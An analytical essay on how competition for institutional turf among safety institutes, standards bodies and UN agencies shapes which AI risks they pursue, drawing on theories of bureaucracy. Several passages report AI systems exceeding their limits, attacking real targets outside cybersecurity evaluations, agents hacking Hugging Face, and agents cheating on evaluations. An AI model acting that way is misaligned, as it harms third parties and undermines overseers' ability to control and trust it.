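# How competition for institutional turf shapes which AI risks reach the agenda

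## The claim, the institutions and the risks

In political science, *turf* means the tasks, budget and authority that an organisation treats as its own and defends against others. Public bodies have long fought over turf, and scholars have long suspected that these fights affect which problems governments notice. Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently become one of the things they fight over. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, describes how national governments, most multilateral organisations and a shifting set of coalitions all started AI policy initiatives after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The question is whether turf shapes which dangers of AI these bodies work on, and whether it creates a lasting tilt towards or away from catastrophes, loss of control over AI systems, or the harms that people already suffer.

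UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, tested three language models and named stereotyping as the danger. One was GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The models had "a strong and very significant tendency to reinforce gender stereotypes", Leona Verdadero, who wrote the analysis, said in Tech & Learning's *UN Research Sheds Light On AI Bias*. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts also examined GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4, but named a different danger, misuse of personal data. They asked how OpenAI, the developer, had sourced its training data and whether its practices complied with privacy law, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. They published their findings in May 2026, three years after the federal office opened the case. OpenAI had trained its earlier ChatGPT models in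 breach of Canadian privacy laws, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, and has since retired them.

Public bodies probably focus on different AI risks mostly because they have different jobs. A privacy commissioner enforces a privacy statute, and UNESCO promotes its recommendation on AI ethics. Neither is expected to check whether a model can break into a company's network, and other public bodies do that. This division of work is harmless as long as somebody covers each serious danger and the attention it gets bears some relation to its size. The claim about turf is that the division can fail predictably, because each organisation has its own reasons to see some dangers and overlook others.

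### Terms

An organisation's *mandate* is the set of tasks that a law, treaty, resolution or ministerial decision formally assigns to it. Mandate often differs from turf, because staff can regard a subject as theirs although nobody assigned it to them, and they can neglect a task that was assigned. The neutral term for taking up work beyond the formal mandate is *mandate expansion*; critics call it "mission creep".

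The *principal* is the government or other authority that created, funds or directs the organisation. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its principal is easy to identify. UNESCO answers to nearly two hundred member states that disagree with one another, which probably gives its staff more freedom. Those staff are its *secretariat*, the permanent employees of an international organisation as distinct from its member states. When a headline says "the UN" has warned about AI, it may mean that governments voted for a text or that an official gave a speech. The difference matters here because theories of turf are mostly about the officials.

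*Competence* means the expertise, tools and staff that an organisation already has. (Lawyers, especially in the European Union, also use the word for legal authority.) *Framing* means describing a problem so that certain causes, remedies and responsible bodies seem natural. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates from data on ten countries that at least 20 million children have used AI and that about two million have asked it for advice on things that worry them (Global Issues, *Children are turning to AI for homework*, 2026). UNICEF is concerned that safeguards for children lag behind. A consumer regulator could describe the same conversations as a defective product, and a machine-learning researcher could describe them as a model that has learned to please its users. Each description makes a different body seem responsible. An organisation has *problem ownership* once others accept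 that it is entitled to define the problem and say what should be done about it.

Governments can also set the framing. By November 2026 the US federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The government's testing centre now has the term in its name.

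An *agenda* is the set of problems that an organisation or government is working on at a given time. Speeches are weaker evidence of an agenda than staff, money and published work.

### Three groups of risk

*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or human extinction. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human direction, with no reliable way to correct or stop them. *Near-term harms* are those already happening or expected soon, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy violations and job loss. These categories can overlap because the first is defined by size, the second by cause and the third by timing.

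Official and expert lists mix different kinds of risk. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a UK summit in November 2023, singled out deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" in the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Fifteen months later, Kerry and colleagues put bias, false or malicious content, stronger cyberattacks and privacy intrusions at the top of the risks that were already evident, and treated bioweapons separately as a dual-use problem.

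Cyberattacks best show how near-term and catastrophic risks overlap. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, which is advice about a present danger. The same skill used against a power grid or a chain of hospitals could kill many people. An office therefore has some choice over whether to classify the risk as "near-term" or "catastrophic".

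Loss of control can begin with non-catastrophic incidents. During 2026, several AI systems instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation attacked real targets outside the exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran simulated versions of such evaluations and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Humans could still stop the systems that attacked real targets, so those incidents don't meet the full definition of loss of control. They might be what its early stages look like, and they are also computer security failures with victims.

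The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has another way of sorting. It separates an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction results in actual harm, from an *AI hazard*, a situation that could plausibly lead to such harm. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, gives both definitions in its guide to international AI bodies and explains that the OECD's monitor counts events using a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Even if no official intends it, a count built this way will tend to make near-term harms look like most of the problem, because discrimination and fraud steadily generate news stories while extinction would generate none until a late stage.

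It is hard to establish that a body neglects a risk, because that requires a view of how much attention the risk deserves. The nearest thing to a shared reference is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 with more than 100 expert authors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report offers evidence about the risks but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An agency head must still decide how to split a budget between bias and bioweapons.

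### Three kinds of institution

An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, whatever its current name (the British one was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). Governments fund these institutes unequally. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the UK institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024/25. The three institutes the paper examines most closely, the British, American and Japanese, had no regulatory powers, so they depended on developers' cooperation or on other parts of government. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but is also a regulator.

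A *standards body* writes technical or management requirements for others to adopt. Membership fees and sales of the standards typically cover its running costs, while the experts who draft the standards are mostly paid by outside employers, often companies with a stake in the result. The body cannot force anyone to comply with a standard, but a law, contract or customer can require compliance.

*UN agencies* produce recommendations, studies, training and technical help, and give governments a place to negotiate. Member states fund most of them through compulsory and voluntary contributions, though WIPO, the intellectual property agency, earns most of its income from fees. The agencies cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI cannot make rules.

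The boundaries between safety institutes and standards bodies are unclear. The US testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Araujo and colleagues record the complaint that safety institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. One would expect such a complaint where turf is at stake, though it could also be correct.

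The match between an agency's field and its concerns is easiest to see in the UN family. According to RTR's guide, the International Telecommunication Union works on AI in telecommunications, UNESCO on ethics in education and culture, WIPO on copyright and patents, and the International Monetary Fund on finance, inequality and tax. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a platform called "AI for Atoms". In a report covered by Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral*, UN Women warned in July 2026 that language models associate women with home and men with careers. But much of this activity doesn't concern risks. The refugee agency, for instance, uses AI to forecast where displaced people will go. An agency's slant can lie in its choice to treat AI as an opportunity, before it considers which risk to rank first.

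### The claim in five premises

The suspicion that competition for turf distorts the AI agenda combines several claims, and people who argue about it are often disputing different ones.

1. Officials gain from holding jurisdiction. The gain might be money, autonomy or reputation, and theories differ on which matters most. The premise fails where a new task brings blame and no budget, in which case a sensible official will try to hand it to somebody else.

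2. They have room to take up new issues. A principal can write instructions so tight that staff have little to decide. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's official page, directs its national-security evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording seems to leave little space for speculative scenarios about loss of control. Yet the same page features a research post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, so there is some room, or at least some overlap.

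3. They describe problems in terms of the expertise they have. A team of security testers will tend to produce findings about security. The UN pattern fits this premise, but it fits formal mandates just as well, and the telling cases are those where an organisation had a choice.

4. Those descriptions change what gets worked on. If nobody acts on an agency's account of the problem, its slant is a curiosity. Some documents clearly do travel: Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives survey results in which 36% of organisations cited ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, and 33% cited NIST's framework. Being cited as an influence is some way short of having shifted a company's priorities from one risk to another.

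5. The resulting slant has a consistent direction that other causes do not explain. The other causes include the wishes of governments, the influence of industry, and new evidence about what AI can do.

The full claim requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the full claim would have about a one in three chance. The premises are surely not independent, but the calculation is a useful reminder that a claim can be unlikely even when each of its premises is likely. Most of the theory behind the first three premises comes from studies of other policy fields, so applying it to AI bodies is an inference.

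Premise 5 looks like the weakest. The others could all be true without producing an overall tilt, because a hundred offices that each favour their own speciality might together cover the risks quite well. They would miss a danger that lies outside everyone's speciality. Loss of control was arguably such a danger until 2023, since none of the established UN agencies in RTR's guide specialises in it. If the theory applies here, older bodies should be slow to take it up, while institutes that hired AI safety researchers should give it a lot of attention.

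Some cases fit poorly with a simple version of that prediction. A Singaporean government agency tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and two other models for racial, cultural and gender bias in an exercise with "AI Safety" in its title, according to Magzter's *S'pore Study Flags Racial, Cultural, Gender Biases in AI Models*. The agency said it did this because most testing reflects the concerns of North America and Western Europe, which sounds more like a national priority than a professional habit.

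In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). A simple turf theory would predict a speech about surveillance and discrimination. The theory could still fit, because the speech presented AI as a source of new threats to people's rights, which are his office's field. But Türk's spokeswoman pointed to the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. If that incident changed minds in the office, the cause was new evidence rather than competition for turf.

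When an agency behaves as predicted, rival explanations usually predict the same behaviour. When the US centre evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the dangers it reported were security flaws, censorship and threats to US national security (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Staff at a technical agency know how to test for security flaws, and the centre's current task list includes assessing "adversary" systems. Staff competence and the principal's wishes would both lead the centre to report such dangers, so the DeepSeek case alone cannot separate their effects.

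People sometimes confuse this claim with the stronger charge that officials act in bad faith, talking up dangers they privately doubt or keeping quiet about ones they believe in, to win money and posts. Showing that would take evidence about private beliefs, such as leaked memos or testimony from former staff. The five premises don't require such evidence. For example, people who join a privacy regulator tend to care about privacy already, and they find privacy violations because the office trains them in privacy law and gives them the means to look.

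A narrow focus can also start with ministers rather than officials. Critics fault the first safety institutes for potentially neglecting fairness and bias, but Araujo and colleagues also give a reason for the narrowness: agencies that already oversee particular sectors can better handle most of AI's effects, while the most advanced models change fast enough to need a dedicated body. On that account, the staff are following a mandate whose focus ministers chose.

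An institution's behaviour reveals little about its motives. In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the commissioner concluded that the ChatGPT investigation "further reinforces the need to modernize Canada's privacy laws". An office that wanted a broader law to enforce would say this, but so would a regulator who had just spent three years applying an old statute to a new technology and probably knew better than anyone where the statute fell short.

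## What officials want: budgets, autonomy and reputation

Motives are hard to infer from behaviour, so scholars of bureaucracy have often assumed a motive, worked out what behaviour should follow from it, and then looked for that behaviour. Money is the obvious motive to try first for premise 1, that officials gain from holding jurisdiction.

### A bureau that wants the largest budget

Niskanen (1968) assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that the head of a government bureau tries to obtain the largest possible total budget. Officials may care about salary, power, public reputation or making changes in the public interest, but he argued that all of these rise with the budget, so the budget can serve as a proxy for them.

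The second assumption is that a bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme in exchange for a budget, rather than selling its output by the unit as a firm does. The sponsor can only accept or reject the offer, and the budget must at least cover the cost of the promised output. The model also assumes that a single bureau produces a single service, and that the sponsor does not know what the service really costs.

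Suppose a testing office produces Q units of its service a year. The sponsor values Q units at 100Q − Q², so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before, and every unit costs 60. The sponsor would do best to buy until the value of the next unit, 100 − 2Q, falls to 60, which happens when Q is 20. Twenty units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, for a net benefit of 400.

The office would like a budget of more than 1,200. If nobody outside the office knows the costs, its staff can propose 40 units for 2,400 and refuse to discuss anything smaller. Forty units are worth 4,000 − 1,600 = 2,400 to the sponsor, so it is just willing to pay. They cost 40 × 60 = 2,400, so the office can just deliver them. An auditor would find no waste, because each unit is produced at the lowest possible cost. But the fortieth unit costs 60 and is worth only about 20, and the losses on the second twenty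 units cancel the entire gain on the first twenty.

A cheaper service also produces ordinary waste. If each unit cost 30, the office would stop at 50 units, because another would be worth nothing to the sponsor. It would collect 2,500 for work that could be done for 1,500, and its managers would have no reason to find out the true cost, let alone reveal it.

The important result for AI is that a bureau's budget grows when its sponsor comes to value its service more. If the cost is again 60 but the sponsor now values the service at 110Q − Q², the efficient output rises from 20 to 25, while the bureau's output rises from 40 to 50 and its budget from 2,400 to 3,000. Officials therefore have a reason to persuade the sponsor that the service is valuable. Niskanen expected them to spend a significant part of their time on promotion, including appeals to a public "need" or a military "requirement"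 that must be met regardless of cost. They could use a sufficiently frightening danger in the same way.

Niskanen's 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, made the budget-maximizing model famous. Niskanen first assumes that sponsors are passive and later lets them pursue their own interests, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013). He concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

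### How well the model has held up

The oversupply depends heavily on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare pointed out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, which means charging the sponsor the most it would pay for each successive unit. If the sponsor in the worked example instead insists on one price per unit and buys as many as it likes, the office can charge no less than 60, and at 60 the sponsor buys 20 units. This is the efficient amount, even though the office's managers still want the largest budget they can get.

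In 1983, Miller and Moe likewise made growth depend on how the legislature oversees the bureau. As they note, Niskanen had revised the model in 1975 to give weight to the *discretionary budget*, the difference between what a bureau receives and the minimum cost of its work. That changes the prediction a good deal. If the office in the example cared only about this slack, it would produce 20 units, charge the full 1,600 they are worth, and keep 400 for pleasant offices and favourite projects. It would not want to grow further.

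Early tests did not support the original version of the model, in which a cheaper service leads to a bigger budget. If the unit cost falls from 60 to 55, for example, the office expands from 40 units to 45 and its budget rises from 2,400 to 2,475. Demand for public services should therefore look elastic, with spending rising as costs fall. *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (McGuire, 1981) compared this prediction, and a second one about public-sector demand for labour, with existing research on government activity, and found support for neither. This counts against the model's assumptions taken together, but doesn't show which one is wrong. Officials might want bigger budgets but fail to get them because the sponsor is less helpless than the model assumes.

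Survey evidence bears more directly on officials' motives. In research reported by Government Executive (2002), Dolan used 1996 data to compare the spending preferences of senior US federal executives with those of the public. The executives wanted more spending than the public on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives. So senior officials don't favour high spending in general, but they could still want more for their own offices, which is the preference the model depends on.

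The growth of real bureaus doesn't settle whether officials maximize their budgets, either. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals of the budget-maximizing model and evidence about it. In one chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, Kiewiet starts by recalling an older, more charitable explanation of why government grew, that richer societies wanted more of what it provides.

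### Autonomy, and tasks that agencies refuse

Agencies do not always try to maximise their budgets. The US Agriculture Department tried to hand over responsibility for food stamps, which accounted for about two-thirds of its budget, according to *Bureaucracy* (1989) by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. A review of the book on the forum LessWrong by davekasten, a policy consultant, lists several more cases. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less Pentagon oversight. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations because its agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could solve a kidnapping.

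Staff at the Social Security Administration were proud of sending pensions out promptly, and had welcomed longer opening hours because these helped claimants. Then Congress required them to decide who was disabled enough to qualify for benefits. The work was slow and adversarial, and morale collapsed.

On Wilson's account, officials want *autonomy*, meaning control over their own core work without rivals or close supervision. *Friend or Foe* (Busuioc, 2016), a study of two European agencies, quotes some of the rules that Wilson thought agencies follow. They look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight organisations that try to perform theirs. They avoid new tasks that are very different from their central mission, and they are wary of joint ventures. Officials who follow these rules will defend their turf fiercely but often decline to enlarge it. An essay in Law & Liberty gives the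 same interpretation of Wilson, that bureaucrats generally seek autonomy more than growth.

After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI resisted remaking itself as a counterterrorism agency because its leaders were concerned about the bureau's long-term responsibilities. It resisted even though the threat was terrifying and the government badly wanted the work done, which suggests that fear and money are not enough to draw an agency to a catastrophic risk.

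Wilson's evidence is based on well-chosen examples, however, and for every agency that turned down a task, several others may have accepted one without attracting comment. Wilson rejected the idea that agencies consistently maximise anything, and doubted that there would ever be a theory of organisations worth the name. Later work has not clarified matters much, and Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2019) complain that scholars define and measure bureaucratic autonomy in so many ways that their findings do not build on one another.

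The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumes that officials are self-interested, but he argues that senior civil servants want interesting, high-status work in a small unit close to ministers more than they want a bigger budget. They decide most of a bureau's policy, and a bigger budget does little for them personally, since much of it may go straight to contractors or benefit claimants. When cuts come, they may willingly give up routine operations and keep the policy advice. Dunleavy calls this *bureau-shaping*.

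Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, adds that even the early self-interest models made opposite predictions about output. Models based on budget maximisation predicted that agencies would produce too much, while those based on *rent seeking*, where officials profit from artificial scarcity, predicted that they would produce far too little. Both assumed that ministers and legislators were very poorly informed.

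### Reputation and blame

A legislature can always take back an agency's autonomy, so the agency needs something else to sustain it. Daniel Carpenter, an American political scientist, argues that autonomy comes from *reputation*, meaning what an agency's various audiences believe about its distinctive abilities, roles and duties. Politicians risk losing support if they attack an agency that voters, professions and interest groups all regard as uniquely good at something.

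Carpenter's history of US agencies between 1862 and 1928 describes how Post Office officials were the main force behind a federal anti-pornography law in 1873 and an anti-lottery law in 1890. Prohibitionists, vice-suppression societies and doctors opposed to abortion backed the officials, and the Post Office gained considerable power to police public morals. When President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress later tried to use that power against political opponents, the officials refused.

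Agencies don't always avoid unfamiliar tasks. Postal officials sought the job of policing obscenity, though it was quite different from delivering letters. They had allies who cared intensely about the danger, and each prosecution was a visible success. An agency that cares about its reputation will probably take on a new danger under those conditions and leave it alone otherwise.

Audiences can judge an agency on its results, technical skill, moral commitments or respect for procedure, and success on one can hurt its reputation on another. An AI testing office might impress engineers with a difficult experiment but lose the trust of civil-rights groups that think it has ignored discrimination.

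Scholars of *blame avoidance* study what officials are afraid of losing, while reputation theorists look mostly at what agencies build. In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how officials avoid blame. They may manage presentation, such as by using spin or keeping a low profile. They may also change the organisation, for example by giving somebody else formal responsibility, or set up routines so that whatever happens, the staff followed the procedure. Hood doesn't regard all of this as bad, because arguments about blame can establish who was responsible.

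Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish *anticipatory* blame avoidance, before anything has gone wrong, from the *reactive* kind that follows a failure. The anticipatory kind matters more for an agenda because an official who expects trouble can decline the task, define it narrowly, or pass it to a new body. A government might therefore set up an AI office partly to have somebody else to blame, although research on failures in the Scottish and English school-exam systems casts doubt on how well delegation protects ministers.

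Fear of blame can also push officials to work on a risk. An agency faces little criticism for ignoring a risk that isn't yet well known, but if a public disaster follows, it is the first agency called to testify. The same fear can therefore lead officials to neglect a risk for years and then suddenly take an interest in it.

### When agencies share turf

Some agencies cooperate willingly rather than defend their turf. Busuioc compares two European Union agencies that depend on national authorities but cannot compel them to cooperate. Europol supports police work against cross-border crime, and Frontex coordinates the guarding of the EU's external borders. Both fields are sensitive for national governments, but national police forces held back from Europol while national border guards worked closely with Frontex. The study draws on documents and 21 interviews, including five with current or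 former directors and deputy directors.

Busuioc attributes this to the different ways police and border guards earn their reputations. A detective gets credit for solving a case at home, and sending data to Europol risks letting somebody else solve it. One interviewee imagined the partner agency announcing, "I did it, I solved the case, I'm the hero." National forces still exchanged information when they needed to, but preferred informal channels. A House of Lords report that Busuioc cites found that up to 80% of bilateral exchanges between the liaison offices bypassed the formal systems. Europol responded by publicising its successes, which Busuioc thinks may have made things worse, because national police saw each success as a case they might have lost.

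Border guards had the opposite incentives. Most internal border checks in Europe have gone, so a failure in Greece can lead to an asylum backlog in Sweden. Joint operations helped national services avoid visible failure and left the host country in charge. The extra officers came from other national services, and Frontex had no guards of its own to take the credit. National officials objected to the idea of giving it some. One predicted that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex."

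That last detail is the best evidence in the study, since it suggests that the same officials in the same field would turn defensive once a partner could compete for credit. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because there are only two cases and much of the testimony about why police withheld data comes from people at Europol, who had their own reasons to blame the police. Agencies can also fail to cooperate just because they have always worked separately. Foley (2016), studying counterterrorism in the United States and Britain, attributes the American difficulties with joint operations to divided national institutions and informal routines, and criticises accounts that rely on bureaucratic politics.

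If Busuioc is right, a regulator is likely to cooperate readily with an AI safety institute that helps with technical tests and lets the regulator announce the results, but to resist one that publishes its own verdicts on the companies the regulator oversees, even if the tests are identical.

### What the theories predict about AI

Premise 1 holds up in a modest form. Officials generally value control over their core work and will fight to keep it. The stronger version, that they gain from almost any new task, looks false, and the food-stamps and FBI cases would be hard to explain if it were true.

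The predictions below are inferences, and each assumes that one motive dominates.

| What officials mainly want | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Near-term harms |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget | Claim them and stress the worst case, if the sponsor will pay for that | Claim them if they pay better |
| Autonomy | Claim them only if they fit existing work and no rival holds them | Defend those already held and refuse the rest |
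| Interesting, high-status work | Take the research and the advice to ministers | Leave complaints and inspections to others |
| A reputation for competence | Take the parts that yield visible results | Take those where important audiences can see success |
| Freedom from blame | Stay away until the public expects action | Prefer issuing guidance to answering for outcomes |

The "if" in the first row matters because, in Niskanen's model, an agency's budget depends on how much its sponsor values the agency's work. A government worried about loss of control will fund work on it, while one that regards the subject as science fiction but fears foreign hackers will fund cybersecurity. Two equally ambitious agency heads could therefore build different agendas under different governments.

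Niskanen also favored some overlap between bureaus, which was unusual. He blamed reformers who merge similar bureaus for protecting monopolies, and recommended letting bureaus produce one another's services. By that reasoning, the duplication between safety institutes and standards bodies that critics complain about might reduce oversupply. But his model has bureaus competing on cost. If AI bodies compete for attention instead, each could have a reason to describe the danger it handles as the worst.

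Preventing loss of control is an unattractive task for officials concerned with reputation or blame. If they succeeded, nothing would happen, and no office could prove that it was the reason. A warning that comes to nothing damages an office's credibility, and approving a model that then does serious damage could lead to its closure. Officials presumably worry more about failures that people survive than about human extinction, since nobody would be left to blame them for the latter. They can reduce these risks to their reputation by turning the danger into a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, could use its simulated company network to display technical skill without promising to prevent a real attack. This fits reputation theory well, but testing is also the institute's job.

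US agencies have competed over who tests frontier models. This is at least some evidence that avoiding blame was not their main motive in this case, since officials who feared blame for the testing could have left it to a rival agency. It helps much less in distinguishing between budget, autonomy and reputation as motives, because each gives an agency a reason to want the work.

Turf-seeking alone cannot predict which AI risks a public body will take up. An observer can explain an institute's decision to work on loss of control as an attempt to expand its turf, and a decision not to as an attempt to protect its turf from a dangerous distraction. The idea is testable only if researchers specify the motive in advance and find a case where different motives would lead to different choices. For example, a budget-maximiser should accept a well-funded task with a high chance of public failure,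 while a blame-avoider should refuse it. An offer of less money but more independence would similarly distinguish officials who want larger budgets from those who want autonomy.

Cases where an agency refused a task are the most informative and the hardest to find, because agencies rarely announce what they turned down. Researchers have used job postings to track what international organisations take on, but refusals don't appear in them. Wilson could draw on decades of American administrative history, whereas most AI safety institutes are about three years old.

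## How international secretariats move into new fields

Governments write the mandates of international organisations, approve their budgets and can protest when staff stray from their mandate. Political scientists have therefore argued for decades about premise 2, that officials have room to take up new issues. Some think powerful states use secretariats to get what they want, a view known as *state control*. Others think secretariat staff have their own aims and a good deal of freedom to pursue them, a view known as *bureaucratic autonomy*.

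### Where a secretariat gets its authority

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore made an influential case that international organisations can act independently of the states that create them. Field studies of the World Bank, UN peacekeeping and the European Union all described staff with agendas of their own. Theorists of international relations mostly treated such organisations as tools of states, but Barnett and Finnemore said they had found no detailed study of a real organisation that supported this view.

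One explanation comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that bureaucrats draw power from two sources. One is the modern willingness to obey impersonal rules. People who would resent an order from a rival will often accept it from an official applying a procedure. UN peacekeepers rely on this when they say they are neutral and simply carrying out Security Council resolutions, and UN officials spend a lot of time protecting that image. The other source is knowledge that outsiders lack. For decades the World Bank attracted many of the most respected development experts, and it influenced development policy far more than its share of the aid money would suggest. In both cases officials make choices that help some people and hurt others, but they can present them as administration.

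Staff use this authority partly to sort people and problems into categories. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee strongly influences who qualifies as one rather than as an economic migrant or guest worker, and thousands of lives depend on that classification. The agency's officials also came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, so saw no need to consult them about decisions such as when to send them home.

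Officials can also change what a familiar word covers, which Barnett and Finnemore call fixing meanings. "Security" used to mean safety from foreign armies, so soldiers and defence ministries were in charge of it. After the Cold War, officials at several international organisations argued that individuals, as well as states, need security, and that economic, environmental and political conditions can threaten it. Under that definition, a development agency has security work to do. The argument over whether "AI safety" includes discrimination looks similar, because a broad definition gives human rights bodies a role in a subject otherwise left to people who test models.

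International organisations can expand even when their staff are not seeking turf. When the UN and the European Union began training police in other countries, their staff reasoned that professional police need courts and prisons, that courts need lawyers, and that lawyers need a code of law. Each step made sense, and police training grew into an attempt to rebuild a country's legal system. Barnett and Finnemore accept that organisations care about money and turf but doubt that these are their main concerns. They note that many staff at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations in the 1990s, whereas staff trying to maximise their budgets, as Niskanen assumes, would have welcomed it.

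A defender of state control can answer that strong states favour most of these categories and norms anyway, so secretariats are just passing on their wishes. Barnett and Finnemore concede that this is sometimes true, and say that only close study of how particular policies began can show when. One of their own examples supports this objection, because the body that classed human rights abuses in apartheid South Africa as a threat to security was the Security Council, a committee of governments. They also chose their cases to show what secretariats can do, so the cases are poor evidence of how often they do it.

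### How UNESCO took up bioethics

In *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics*, Littoz-Monnet used documents and interviews with the officials involved to reconstruct how UN staff moved into bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. It was an unlikely field for them because people argue about it in public on moral grounds and tend to want politicians rather than civil servants to settle it. No UN agency had a mandate for it either, as she later pointed out in the Graduate Institute's *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020).

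UNESCO acted first, under Federico Mayor, a biochemist who was its Director-General in the late 1980s. He was following American advances in genomics and attempts to patent the human genome. He worried that the genome would become a commercial product and wanted an international text to protect it.

UNESCO did not have the expertise to draft an international standard on bioethics. In 1993 it set up the International Bioethics Committee, a group of 36 outside experts, to work out how. Member states nominated candidates, but the Director-General chose among them and prepared the agenda with the committee's officers. Several members were Nobel laureates. A UNESCO official told Littoz-Monnet that the group's "undisputable intellectual authority" made the drafting possible, even though member states had shown little interest in international standards.

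Most of these experts were biologists, neurologists or doctors. A smaller number were lawyers, and very few were ethicists. Littoz-Monnet sees this as an extension of scientific authority to moral questions. Expertise in chemistry is a poor qualification for deciding what people may do with embryos, though a committee of philosophers might have had trouble with the genetics.

UNESCO's constitution mentions human rights but not genetics, so its staff described bioethics as a human rights issue. The first result was the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which member states adopted in 1997. Two more declarations followed, on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in general in 2005. A small bioethics unit had grown into a division, and in 2003 Mayor's successor, Koïchiro Matsuura, made the ethics of science and technology one of UNESCO's five priorities.

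The secretariat also built a following by helping governments set up national bioethics committees from 2005 onward. Fourteen of these committees existed by the time Littoz-Monnet was writing. UNESCO officials considered them among the most important ways to put the declarations into practice.

The World Health Organization (WHO) arrived later, though one might have expected it to lead on bioethics from the start. Littoz-Monnet describes what followed as often a "turf struggle" over who would govern the field. In 2002 the WHO's head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, created a department for ethics and health. American and French bodies had started a regular summit of national ethics committees in 1996, and the WHO ran its permanent secretariat instead of appointing a committee of its own. It also enlisted university research centres as official partners. To qualify, a centre needed at least two years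 of work with the WHO and a work plan that matched the WHO's priorities. These partners did much of the training and supplied knowledge that the small Geneva office lacked.

### Expanding without an announcement

A secretariat that starts work in a new field can provoke governments that want to keep control of that field and other agencies that want it for themselves. In the Graduate Institute interview, Littoz-Monnet names three tactics that helped UNESCO and the WHO avoid this reaction.

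*Naturalisation* means treating new work as an obvious consequence of the problem's global nature or the existing mandate, so that there is nothing to announce. When officials at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) took up the ethics of genetic resources and biotechnology, they wrote that ethical considerations were "inherent in the Organization's programmes". Something similar may have happened at UNESCO. Lenoir (1996), then president of UNESCO's three-year-old bioethics committee, called bioethics an "Essential Issue for the United Nations System" in the subtitle of *Bioethics and UNESCO*. By 2021 the link seemed settled, and the *IBC newsletter* (Romanian National Commission for UNESCO, 2021) introduced the bioethics programme by referring to UNESCO's "specialized mandate in the social and human sciences".

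*Technicalisation* means making a subject look technical. Officials can do this through their choice of words, by dividing a controversy into narrow topics, or by keeping the work away from political debate. WHO staff, for example, wrote guidelines on specific matters such as organ transplantation and tuberculosis care. Abha Saxena, a WHO official, described the organisation's recommendations as "evidence based, factual, inclusive, neutral". That description may well have been accurate, but organ transplantation also raises questions that evidence alone cannot settle, such as who should get a scarce kidney.

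*Expertisation* means using experts to justify the organisation's involvement, either by appointing a prestigious group, as UNESCO did, or by working with universities, as the WHO did. Michèle Jean, who presided over UNESCO's committee from 2002 to 2005, said that having experts prepare the 2005 declaration produced "an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue".

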